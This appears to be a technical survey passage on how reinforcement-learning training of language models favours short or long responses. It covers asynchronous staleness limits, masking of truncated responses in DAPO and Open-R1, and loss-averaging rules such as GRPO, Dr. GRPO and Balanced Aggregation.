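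A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters predicts how much text each attempt still has to generate, and updates its estimate while the attempt waits for a tool. The predicted order closely matched the real one, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Attempts in quick groups get GPU time and cache memory first, and can interrupt attempts in slower groups. The system saves the interrupted text and continues it later.

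This goes further than first-finished-first-out, because it makes the quick groups finish even sooner. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why it should not bias the training data:

- Changing the order of generation does not change the policy that writes the responses. It can only change how old they are when the trainer uses them.
- An asynchronous system lets generation run only a limited distance ahead of training, so only a limited number of short attempts can overtake a long one.
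- When an attempt reaches the last model version under which it is still valid, VenusRL gives it top priority until it finishes.

VenusRL's developers tested it on software-engineering tasks with up to 300 turns and 128,000 tokens per attempt, discarding any attempt whose generation spanned three or more versions of the model. VenusRL trained 1.07 to 3.26 times as fast as Slime, a widely used open-source framework, and 1.06 to 4.24 times as fast as another system, RollFlash. Some of this speedup did not come from favouring quick groups. In strictly synchronous training, where the order of generation cannot affect which responses the trainer gets, VenusRL was still up to 1.85 times as fast as the other systems, mainly because it managed cache memory better.

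Over 100 training steps with a 4-billion-parameter model, VenusRL discarded no more of the longest attempts than Slime or RollFlash did. RollFlash discarded the most, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to newer attempts repeatedly going ahead of older ones. A real system can therefore pass over long attempts until it discards them, and giving them priority in time appears to help. All three systems reached nearly the same training reward in the one setting where the paper shows curves.

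This is reasonable evidence that VenusRL treats long attempts no worse than its competitors. It is weaker evidence that the sample is unbiased, because the competitors also discard old attempts. A comparison on held-out tasks with a system that keeps every attempt would be more informative.

### Which bound the argument needs

The second of the three reasons depends on a cap on unfinished work. Suppose an update needs 32 groups, half of all prompts produce long groups, and the short groups always finish first. With no cap, the system can keep launching prompts until it has another 32 short groups, so the trainer never receives a long one.

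Now suppose the system can have at most 64 groups in progress, starting with 32 short and 32 long. The first update uses the 32 short ones. Their replacements are 16 short and 16 long groups, so 48 of the 64 are now long. The second update needs 32 groups but only 16 short ones exist, so it has to include 16 long ones, as does every later update. The cap therefore restores an even mix after one skewed batch, even if the scheduler always takes short groups first.

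An age limit can undo this. If the system discards the 32 long groups after the first update because they are too old, it has room for 64 new groups, half of which are again short. The second update and every later one then use 32 short groups.

VenusRL has both kinds of bound, so the third reason, the promotion of old attempts, matters a great deal. Promotion saves an attempt that other attempts have delayed, provided it can finish before its last valid version expires, but not one that would take too long even with top priority from the start.

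### How an age limit becomes a length limit

*Laminar* (2025), another asynchronous training system, uses the term "inherent staleness" for the number of updates the trainer makes while a response is being generated. This number depends only on how long the response takes to generate and how fast the trainer works, so long responses are staler when they reach the trainer, even if nothing delays them.

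For example, if an engine writes 50 tokens of a response per second and the trainer updates the model every two minutes, a response ages by one version for every 6,000 tokens. If the system discards any response that began more than two versions ago, it keeps all responses of up to 12,000 tokens, provided the trainer uses them as soon as they finish. Between 12,000 and 18,000 tokens, whether it keeps a response depends on when in the update cycle the response began, and it discards a larger share as length increases. It discards all responses longer than 18,000 tokens.

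The cutoff also depends on the hardware. If more training GPUs cut the time per update to one minute, the trainer would lose some responses longer than 6,000 tokens and all those longer than 9,000. If finished responses instead waited through one two-minute update before the trainer used them, it would lose some longer than 6,000 tokens and all those longer than 12,000. Changing the update time or the wait to gain speed therefore also changes which response lengths the model can learn from.

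Laminar sets no age limit and relies on keeping the engines busy and their weights up to date. Inherent staleness in its runs was typically below three updates. DORA and VenusRL both set limits, but DORA waits for old responses instead of discarding them as VenusRL does, which takes time but does not select by length.

Upstage's Solar Open 2 drops responses that have too few fresh tokens, which leaves some groups incomplete. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, if more than half of a group's responses are still valid, the system duplicates valid ones until the group is back to its original size. Otherwise it discards the whole group. Suppose a group has four short and four long responses, and three of the long ones expire. The repaired group has eight responses again, but only five are distinct, four short and one long. If one more response expired, the system would discard the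 group, and that update would not use the prompt.

### Age from generation and age from waiting

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, separate the age that comes from a response's own length from the age that comes from waiting for the trainer. They define a response's age as the average over its $T$ tokens:

$$\bar{k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c - v_t) \;+\; (j - c)$$

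Here $v_t$ is the version of the model that wrote token $t$, $c$ is the trainer's version when the response finishes, and $j$ is the trainer's version when it uses the response. The first term is generation staleness and the second is waiting staleness. If version 10 wrote half of a response and version 11 wrote the other half, and the response finished under version 11 but the trainer did not use it until version 14, its generation staleness is 0.5 and its waiting staleness is 3.

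Length affects the first term directly. The second term depends on how many finished responses are ahead in the pool, so a limit on waiting time should treat short and long responses much more equally.

In the runs that Li and colleagues examined, the engines produced responses faster than the trainer could use them. Waiting staleness rose as the pool filled, while generation staleness stayed fairly stable. Their method, PACE, therefore rejects finished responses only when the pool exceeds a target size. If the target is 100 and the pool holds 150, the intended rejection rate is a third.

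PACE ranks responses for rejection by their waiting staleness plus a reduced amount of their generation staleness. The reduction depends on how much the model's probabilities for the text have changed since it was generated. A long response therefore receives little penalty for its long generation time if the current model would still be about as likely to write it.

Li and colleagues compared this ranking with two simpler ones, using the same rule for how much to reject. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems, and let the smaller one run code. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six held-out benchmarks.

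| Training method | Maths | Maths with code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1 | 45.1 |
| Asynchronous, nothing rejected | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| Rejecting by reduced generation staleness only | 36.2 | 44.2 |
| Rejecting by total staleness | 39.2 | 45.8 |
| PACE | 41.3 | 47.9 |

The asynchronous run that rejected nothing did worst or nearly worst on both tasks, so keeping every response is not enough if the trainer uses them too late. Rejecting responses by generation staleness alone gave no improvement on maths. It gave most of the benefit on maths with code, perhaps because any rejection shortened the queue.

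The best evidence that an age limit favours easy problems comes from the runs that rejected by total staleness. Late in maths training, these runs had a higher training reward than synchronous training but lower held-out accuracy (39.2 percent against 41.1). In a separate test with a fixed model, groups with lower accuracy tended to be older. Li and colleagues suggest the higher training reward may partly reflect a shift toward easier problems, because rejecting by total staleness can remove harder ones.

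The pattern fits, but accuracy did not fall everywhere. On maths with code, rejecting by total staleness slightly beat synchronous training. The scores also come from the checkpoint with the best average in the first 300 steps, which favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates. The fixed-model test related age to accuracy, so the role of length is inferred from the fact that harder problems tend to need longer responses.

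PACE took 28 seconds per update on maths, compared with 26 for asynchronous training without rejection and 97 for synchronous training. It discards some finished responses, which wastes the work of generating them. A developer whose pool keeps overflowing could instead move GPUs from generation to training. This would shorten the wait without rejecting anything, but the model would be updated more times while each long response is being written, so long responses would be more out of date when they finish.

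## Masking responses that hit the length limit: DAPO, Open-R1 and the gap between training reward and validation

Even a system that waits for the slowest responses usually limits response length, because a model stuck in a loop might never stop. A truncated response normally has no final answer to score. Developers score it as a failure, mask it from the loss, or reduce the reward gradually as responses approach the limit.

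### What scoring and masking do to length

In the two-length example, short responses are right 40 percent of the time and long ones 80 percent. Suppose the limit now cuts off every long response before it reaches an answer.

| Treatment of long responses | Baseline | Push per launched response |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed to finish | 0.6 | +0.10 |
| Cut off and scored zero | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Cut off and masked, but still counted in the baseline | 0.2 | −0.05 |
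| Cut off, masked and left out of the baseline | 0.4 | 0 |

Scoring long responses zero pushes the model toward short outputs in two ways, which contribute equally. It makes long responses less likely, and it makes short responses more likely by lowering the baseline their rewards are compared with. Masking alone removes only the first effect.

The claim by kalomaze that masking puts no pressure on the model is exactly right if the baseline also excludes masked responses. But in the masking he criticizes, they still count in the baseline, so some pressure remains.

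How much remains depends on how often the limit applies. If it cuts off a share $q$ of responses, all of them long, and the short ones are right with probability $a$, the push is

$$-q(1-q)\,a \ \text{ when scored zero,} \qquad -q^2(1-q)\,a \ \text{ when masked.}$$

Masking therefore keeps a fraction $q$ of the push toward short responses, where $q$ is the fraction of responses that are truncated. If 30 percent are truncated, 30 percent of the push remains. At 2 percent, almost none remains, so kalomaze's claim is a good approximation when truncation is rare. The remaining push favours short responses in general and does not specifically discourage a model from repeating a phrase until it hits the limit.

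### DAPO's filtering and reward shaping

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced masking, which it called "overlong filtering". Its scoring rule gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including a truncated response. The researchers argued that this punishes sound reasoning just for being long. When they masked truncated responses instead, training became more stable, and a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 36 percent.

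They also proposed a gradual penalty, which the trainer adds to the correctness score. For a response of $|y|$ tokens it is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le 16{,}384 \\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalty zone and scores 0.5 instead of 1. Even at the limit, a correct response scores 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong one. But the penalty can still make long responses score lower on average than short ones. On this scale, the example's short responses average −0.2 and its long ones 0.6 before the penalty, so training would favour short responses once the long ones exceeded about 19,700 tokens.

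The table shows the AIME 2024 scores from the paper's ablation, in percent, alongside reproduction runs from verl's *Recipe* (2025). The *Recipe* documents DAPO in verl, the open-source library that DAPO's developers used.

| Training method | DAPO paper | verl reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + masking truncated responses | 36 | |
| + looser limit on raising token probabilities | 38 | |
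| + gradual length penalty | 41 | 44 |
| + loss averaged over tokens | 42 | 50 |
| + skipping groups with equal rewards | 50 | 52 |

According to the verl documentation, most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, ran without masking because it overlapped with the gradual penalty. verl's version of DAPO doesn't implement masking either. The ablation, however, reads as if each row kept everything above it, which would mean that masking contributed to the final 50 percent.

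The ablation's evidence for masking is therefore a single six-point gain over plain GRPO. The reproductions differ from the paper by two to eight points for nominally the same method, so much of a six-point difference between single runs could come from chance or software details.

kalomaze objects to calling the two techniques overlapping. The penalty makes a short correct response score higher than a long correct one, whereas masking makes no such comparison. The arithmetic above partly supports both sides. When the limit cuts off many responses, masking and the penalty both push towards shorter ones. When it cuts off few, only the penalty still does.

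He acknowledges that a strong enough penalty could make truncation so rare that the mask hardly ever applies, but adds that many public implementations of DAPO leave out the penalty and keep the mask.

### Masking under tight and loose limits

Masking seems to help when the limit is tight. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement-learning techniques, tested masking on two 8-billion-parameter models and found substantial gains with a limit of 8,000 tokens but little benefit at 20,000. Truncated responses at the higher limit were more often repetitive or endless, which deserves a low score, while more of those at the lower limit were ordinary reasoning cut off before it finished.

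In the comparison, masking also reduced the share of truncated responses that were endless repetition. This counts against the worry that masking leaves loops uncorrected, but the share could also have fallen because models trained with masking at 20,000 tokens wrote longer responses. If more ordinary long responses hit the limit, loops make up a smaller share of truncated responses even when they are as common as before.

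*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model trained on maths in four stages, with length limits of 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At the start of the first stage, about 30 percent of responses exceeded the limit. Masking them helped notably in that stage, less in the second and hardly at all in the third. In the last stage, scoring truncated responses as failures worked better than masking them. The table shows percent accuracy after that stage, with two token limits at test time.

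| Test | Masked, 32,000 | Scored as failures, 32,000 | Masked, 64,000 | Scored as failures, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The differences on AIME are small relative to the noise from repeated sampling, which alone gives the AIME 2024 score a standard deviation of 0.7 points. They also shrink when both models are given a higher token limit, which suggests that part of the masked model's disadvantage came from writing responses too long for a 32,000-token limit. The three-point gap on the newer coding test doesn't shrink, so excess length can't explain all of the disadvantage.

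### Open-R1: rising reward and falling test scores

Open-R1 was Hugging Face's public attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. In *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, team member lewtun (2025) logged the team's experiments during April 2025. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on Big-Math, a large collection of maths problems.

In the early runs, the checker gave full marks whenever it couldn't read the reference answer, until the team fixed it. Responses in runs with plain GRPO also suddenly grew very long midway through training. The team suspected that truncated responses were the cause, as the DAPO researchers had, and began to mask every response that never reached its end marker. After that, runs with four updates per batch, which had been unstable, were mostly stable. On some prompts, though, the model still wrote unrelated words without stopping and received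 no reward.

By 11 April, lewtun called masking essential to stability but had found that "although rewards go up, the downstream evals get worse". In a masked run on about 20,000 randomly chosen Big-Math problems, scores on AIME 2024 and MATH500 improved at first and then declined.

lewtun suspected that the training problems were too easy or too unlike the tests. Removing the easier ones raised the test scores and reduced the decline, although one of these runs failed to learn the required answer format and started writing very long responses. Training on DAPO's competition problems instead raised training reward and test scores together.

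The team later gave another explanation, which kalomaze quotes. When they raised the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 128, test scores no longer collapsed and performance was "roughly stable".

kalomaze reads the plots differently. In the ones for Big-Math, he sees a decline with 64 prompts per batch and none yet with 128. In the ones for AIME 2024, he sees a decline with 32, none yet with 64, and perhaps the start of one with 128. If larger batches were the cure, 128 should have been at least as stable as 64 on both. He suspects the masking, because hard problems tend to need long responses and masking removes those from training, but he concedes that there are too many confounding variables to prove it.

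Those variables include the difficulty and source of the problems, the batch size, the number of updates per batch, and a separate reward for correct formatting that also changed response lengths. Neither lewtun nor kalomaze reports held-out scores for two runs that differed only in masking. The team had planned to make masking part of its standard setup. If masking was also on in the run that used DAPO's problems, it alone was not enough to cause the decline.

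Batch settings alone can produce a similar pattern. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) first generated responses to 512 prompts at a time and split them into 16 updates. Responses became shorter, and scores on MATH500 and AIME 2024 fell. With 64 prompts and a single update per batch, responses grew longer throughout training and scores stayed stable. They fixed the problem by making fewer updates on the same data, whereas Open-R1 used more prompts per batch. Their results therefore make the Open-R1 team's explanation more plausible but don't confirm it.

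### How training reward rises without better reasoning

When truncated responses count as zeros, the average training reward is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{mean reward} = \text{share of responses that finish} \times \text{accuracy of those that finish}$$

A model can raise its training reward just by writing less. *ScienceIDE* (2026) trained agents on tasks built from scientific software. On one codebase, the mean reward rose from 0.427 to 0.828 during training, while the share of attempts that ran out of budget fell from 39.5 to 6.6 percent. If those attempts scored zero, finishing more often would by itself have raised the reward to about 0.66, more than half of the gain. On a second codebase, where truncation fell only from 34.1 to 23.8 percent, finishing more often would account for a little over a quarter of the gain by the same calculation.

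Learning to finish within the training limit helps users who set the same limit, but is less useful to those who allow longer responses. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared GRPO with a self-distillation method that produces shorter reasoning, under a limit of 4,096 tokens. Self-distillation achieved high training scores early on, probably because more responses finished. GRPO eventually reached a similar training score and did consistently better on two held-out maths competitions, where self-distillation stopped improving at a lower level.

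An average over only the kept responses can rise while the model gets worse. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, and the model always finishes them and is right 90 percent of the time. On the hard half, it is right 50 percent of the time when it finishes. The table shows what happens if its responses to hard prompts grow longer and the limit cuts off more of them.

| | Early in training | Later in training |
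|---|---|---|
| Hard responses cut off | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy among finished responses | 72% | 83% |
| Accuracy with truncated responses counted as wrong | 65% | 50% |

The reported accuracy rises by 11 points because the average includes fewer hard problems, not because the model has improved at either kind. Masking makes this harder to notice if the developer's charts also leave out the masked responses.

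### Records that reveal the difference

A few records would distinguish better reasoning from a change in which responses count:

- **The lengths of launched and kept responses, side by side.** A widening gap means that the system is dropping or masking more of the long ones.
- **The truncation rate for each level of difficulty.** A stable overall rate can hide a rise on hard problems. The levels should come from a fixed model, so that they don't shift as the policy changes.
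- **The share of groups whose rewards differ.** Only these groups contribute to the update, and masking left too few of them in the stalled run in *What Broke & Why*.
- **Held-out accuracy at a fixed token limit,** with every truncated response counted as wrong, and preferably again at a higher limit.

Open-R1's team charted the truncation rate and found it very useful for spotting runs that were going wrong. But training records can't replace a held-out test, since *What Broke & Why* mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. The test also has to be large enough. The book's ranking of models on 36 problems changed when the test grew to 500 problems.

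Truncation can also distort a held-out comparison, and *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) shows how to measure the distortion. It compared GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, using a limit of 4,352 tokens. The GRPO models wrote longer responses, so the limit cut off 1.3 to 10.3 percent of their responses on the main test, but at most 3.3 percent of those from the fine-tuned models.

The researchers then assumed the worst case for GRPO, counting all of its truncated responses as wrong and all of the other method's as right. GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On less familiar problems, the limit cut off 20 to 55 percent of GRPO's responses, enough to change the comparison, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

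### When reasoning becomes too short

A tight limit and a length penalty both teach a model to reason briefly, and whether this is harmful seems to depend on what the model can already do. In February 2026, Nohara and colleagues trained two small models on maths problems with several kinds and strengths of length penalty. One was a base model that had not yet learned to reason at length, and the other had already learned to do so by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

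The base model's accuracy rose steadily with response length, and stronger penalties consistently lowered it. The other model did best at an intermediate length, with a moderate penalty. The researchers suggest that a base model has to discover useful reasoning through long, exploratory responses, which a penalty discourages.

They also sampled many answers to each problem to see how the second model failed. When its responses were too long, its most common answer was at least as good as before, but its answers varied more, so any single attempt was less reliable. When its responses were too short, its answers also varied, and the most common one was wrong more often. A majority vote could therefore help when responses are too long, but much less when they are too short. The study covers only two models of under two billion parameters, so the best length for larger models may differ.

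Shortening can also be a useful temporary step. During the training stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* with an 8,000-token limit, average length fell from over 5,000 to about 4,000 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4 to 44.6 percent. The next stage, with a 16,000-token limit, raised accuracy to 56.7 percent. A run that skipped the 8,000-token stage reached only 51.8 percent.

This model had also learned long reasoning from R1 before reinforcement learning, so the result fits Nohara and colleagues' account. The version that went on to the next stage had trained with masking, which is further evidence that masking truncated responses doesn't stop a model's responses from getting shorter.

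A short correct response may also be a poor example to learn from. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) cut off responses from two 30-billion-parameter models partway, had the models continue them, and measured how often the continuations were correct. The shorter a correct response had been, the less often its continuations reached the right answer, so some short correct responses were partly guesses. Many incorrect responses contained reasoning that was heading towards a correct solution. Scoring only the final answer therefore rewards some guesses and penalises useful reasoning.

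### Learning from responses that were cut off

A truncated response can still earn a useful reward if it contains an answer that the checker can score. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (October 2026), Yang, Ma and colleagues put three maths problems in each prompt and had the model solve them in order, with a shared limit of 8,000 tokens. The accuracy reward is the number of correct answers divided by three, so the first two answers still count if the limit cuts off the third solution.

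Suppose four responses to the same prompt all hit the limit, after giving zero, one, two and one correct answers. Their mean reward is one third, so the response with two correct answers gets an advantage of +1/3 and the one with none gets −1/3. With one problem per prompt, four responses cut off before an answer would all have an advantage of zero.

In general, if a response has probability $p_c$ of containing $c$ correct answers, a group of $S$ independent responses contains some difference in accuracy reward with probability

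$$1 - \sum_{c=0}^{3} p_c^{\,S}$$

This is zero if the limit is too short for even the first answer, so the method still needs a long enough limit. It also depends on keeping truncated responses in the loss, because masking them would remove the comparisons the method creates.

The shared limit favours shorter reasoning without a penalty on length. Extra text is a disadvantage only when it leaves no room for another correct answer, and it can still be worthwhile if it makes an answer more likely to be right.

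On single problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, Yang and colleagues' method used fewer tokens per training step than ordinary GRPO: 82 percent fewer with a 4-billion-parameter model and 79 percent fewer with an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's accuracy reward rose from 0.142 in the first 50 steps to 0.509 in the last 50, while the average response shrank from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens.

Its average accuracy on nine held-out tests, with one problem per prompt, rose only from 68.8 to 69.7 percent, so much of the increase in training reward probably came from fitting more answers into the limit. The model did use 24 percent fewer tokens on those tests, though its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 6.7 points. The smaller model's average rose from 75.3 to 77.7 percent.

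These scores compare each model with its own starting point. Yang and colleagues report no accuracy for the models trained with the 32,000-token limit, so using fewer tokens may have produced less improvement than longer training responses would have. They also didn't test single problems with the 8,000-token limit, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from giving credit for completed answers.

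## How averaging the loss weights short and long responses: GRPO and its revisions

Training can favour short or long responses even when every response finishes and enters the update. The loss averages over the tokens of many responses, and the averaging rule determines how much weight short and long responses get.

### Three averaging rules

In GRPO, all the tokens of response $i$ share the advantage $A_i$. For a group of $G$ responses with lengths $L_1, \dots, L_G$, the update on fresh data is

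$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} c_i\,A_i \sum_{t=1}^{L_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is token number $t$ of response $i$, and $c_i$ is the weight that the averaging rule gives to each token of that response:

$$\text{GRPO: } c_i = \frac{1}{G\,L_i} \qquad \text{DAPO: } c_i = \frac{1}{L_1 + \dots + L_G} \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } c_i = \frac{1}{G\,M}$$

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, while DAPO averages it over all the tokens in all the responses. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing the summed token loss by a constant $M$, such as the maximum response length. They named the method Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

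Suppose a group has two correct responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and two wrong responses of the same lengths. The correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The table shows each weight multiplied by the group size of four, with $M$ set to 1,000.

| Rule | Length | Per token, correct | Whole response, correct | Per token, wrong | Whole response, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
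| GRPO | 100 | +0.0100 | +1.00 | −0.0100 | −1.00 |
| GRPO | 1,000 | +0.0010 | +1.00 | −0.0010 | −1.00 |
| DAPO | 100 | +0.0018 | +0.18 | −0.0018 | −0.18 |
| DAPO | 1,000 | +0.0018 | +1.82 | −0.0018 | −1.82 |
| Dr. GRPO | 100 | +0.0010 | +0.10 | −0.0010 | −0.10 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1,000 | +0.0010 | +1.00 | −0.0010 | −1.00 |

(Dr. GRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would halve its figures. The table ignores this so that only the averaging differs.)

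*λ-GRPO* (2025) puts all three rules into one formula and lets the training run learn how much to favour long or short responses.

### How GRPO treats right and wrong answers

GRPO gives a short response and a long one the same total weight, so if the long one has ten times as many tokens, each of its tokens counts a tenth as much. Liu and colleagues point out that, per token, this reinforces short correct answers more strongly and penalises long wrong answers less.

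Under DAPO and Dr. GRPO, all tokens in the group count equally, so the long response has ten times the total weight. This weighting matches the policy gradient, although it may look like a bias toward long responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the derivation does not divide that sum by length.

In the example group, GRPO's two effects on overall length cancel, because the push toward the short correct answer is as strong as the push away from the short wrong one. Dividing by response length therefore makes correct answers shorter relative to wrong ones without changing the average length.

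The advantages in a GRPO group always add up to zero, so the correct and wrong responses have the same total weight however few are correct. Low accuracy alone therefore cannot make responses longer. There must also be some other asymmetry, such as a difference in accuracy between short and long responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) nevertheless argues that high accuracy makes responses shorter and low accuracy makes them longer. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) similarly predicts that hard problems lengthen responses until the model solves most of them.

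*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, its shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages. According to the paper, GRPO's division by response length then pushes the model to list fewer objects, which is wrong for crowded images. The paper uses Dr. GRPO's constant instead.

### The Dr. GRPO experiments

The responses of DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew longer as its reward rose, and many researchers took this as a sign of emerging reasoning ability. Liu and colleagues, who published their analysis shortly afterwards in March 2025, suspected that the averaging rule accounted for some of the added length.

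When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on competition maths with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, its responses at first grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while under Dr. GRPO they did not. On five held-out maths tests, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra maths pretraining also wrote longer responses under GRPO.

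These runs removed both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation, so they do not separate the two effects. The team's 7-billion-parameter model, trained with Dr. GRPO, scored 43.3 percent on AIME 2024, but that result also reflects the choice of model, prompt format and training questions.

The team also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, the older method on which GRPO builds, and found that all five divide by length, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

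Later measurements of wrong answers show a similar pattern but are small or indirect. *R²PO* (2026) used 100 grade-school maths problems to compare a base model with one trained for 100 steps with GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) trained models with a related method and found that outputs were longer when the model learned from both correct and wrong responses than when it learned only from correct ones. That fits the account by Liu and colleagues, but the comparison changed the training data, not the averaging rule.

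*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct and on wrong responses, then repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO in case length bias had distorted the results. The performance trends stayed the same. GRPO's averaging can therefore affect length without explaining a difference in accuracy.

### Balanced Aggregation: when wrong answers are longer

Averaging over all tokens creates an imbalance when correct and wrong responses differ in length. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, show this by separating the two sides of the loss. With $k$ correct responses out of $G$, and $N$ tokens in total, the token-averaged objective is proportional to

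$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar{T}_{+}\,\bar{\delta}_{+} - \bar{T}_{-}\,\bar{\delta}_{-}\right)$$

Here $\bar{T}_{+}$ and $\bar{T}_{-}$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong responses, and $\bar{\delta}_{+}$ and $\bar{\delta}_{-}$ are the average token terms for each group, with the advantage factored out. If wrong responses are on average twice as long as correct ones, the wrong group gets twice the weight. Huang and colleagues call this "sign-length coupling" because a response's influence depends on both its length and the sign of its advantage.

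Their remedy, Balanced Aggregation, averages the loss over tokens separately for correct and wrong responses, then weights each average by that group's share of the responses. A long wrong response still counts for more than a short one, but the wrong responses as a group do not gain weight by being longer.

The team trained two models on two sets of maths problems, for 500 steps each, changing only how the loss was averaged. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six tests of maths and coding.

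| Model and training data | GRPO: highest / final | Token average: highest / final | Balanced: highest / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

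Across the four settings, final accuracy averaged 40.2 percent with Balanced Aggregation, 39.3 percent with GRPO's rule and 38.4 percent with the token average. Peak accuracy was nearly the same for all three, so Balanced Aggregation finished ahead because it lost less accuracy late in training. Most of its lead over GRPO's rule came from two settings. In the other two, the difference was about a quarter of a point.

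Huang and colleagues expect the token average to do better when response lengths vary widely, which they say is the case for the 7-billion-parameter model. They expect GRPO's rule to do better when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones, which they say is the case for the smaller model. The results only partly match these expectations. On DAPO-17k, the larger model's final accuracy was higher under GRPO's rule than with the token average, and on Polaris, the smaller model's peak accuracy was slightly higher with the token average.

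The coupling also differs from the bias that Liu and colleagues described. Giving long wrong answers more total weight does not by itself make the expected update deviate from the policy gradient, but in a finite group it can make one side of the loss much larger than the other. In these experiments, the larger model's token-averaged loss drifted far above zero, while the other two losses stayed near zero.

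Nvidia's *FlashREINFORCE* experiment also gives evidence against the simple view that dividing by length makes responses longer. Responses grew when long ones had more weight, but not when all responses counted equally. However, the model was already far into training, and its long failures may have differed from those in early maths training.

### Delta-L Normalization: less noise from long responses

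Long responses also make updates noisier. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025; first titled *ΔL Normalization*) generated 128 responses to one maths question and found that the squared deviation of a response's gradient from the average grew roughly in proportion to the response's length. A long response contains more random choices, and each one adds noise.

If each response's gradient estimates the same true gradient, the most precise average gives noisier estimates less weight. The method therefore weights the summed token gradient of each response by

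$$x_i = \frac{1}{M}\,\frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{L_1^{-\alpha} + \dots + L_G^{-\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives Dr. GRPO's averaging, and setting it to 1 minimises the noise under the paper's assumptions. For one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, the noise relative to the size of the update would be 74 percent higher with DAPO or Dr. GRPO than with $\alpha = 1$. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off, with Dr. GRPO reducing length bias at the price of higher gradient variance.

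The team tested the method on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO reached 86.6 percent accuracy after 1,000 steps. With the new weighting, it reached that level after 375 steps and was 4.6 percentage points ahead after 1,000. The method also did better than the older rules on maths problems and with a 7-billion-parameter model.

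He and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, which assumes that responses of every length estimate the same gradient. When accuracy varies with length, short and long responses can give different gradients on average, so weighting them differently changes what the model learns. At $\alpha = 1$, the 100-token response gets 91 percent of the weight and the 1,000-token response gets 9 percent, the same ten-to-one ratio per token as in GRPO.

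The new method removes a different length effect. GRPO's weights shrink as responses get longer, so if every response grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the update would shrink to a quarter of its size. The new method prevents this because its weights $x_i$ always add up to $1/M$. Most optimizers rescale updates by their recent size, though, which would already offset much of the shrinkage.

### GSPO: weighting and clipping whole responses

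Trainers often make several updates from one batch, so the later updates use responses sampled from an older version of the policy. GRPO handles this with a separate importance weight for every token, and clipping stops a token from contributing once its probability has moved too far in the direction of its advantage. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) computes one weight for the whole response and clips the response as a unit.

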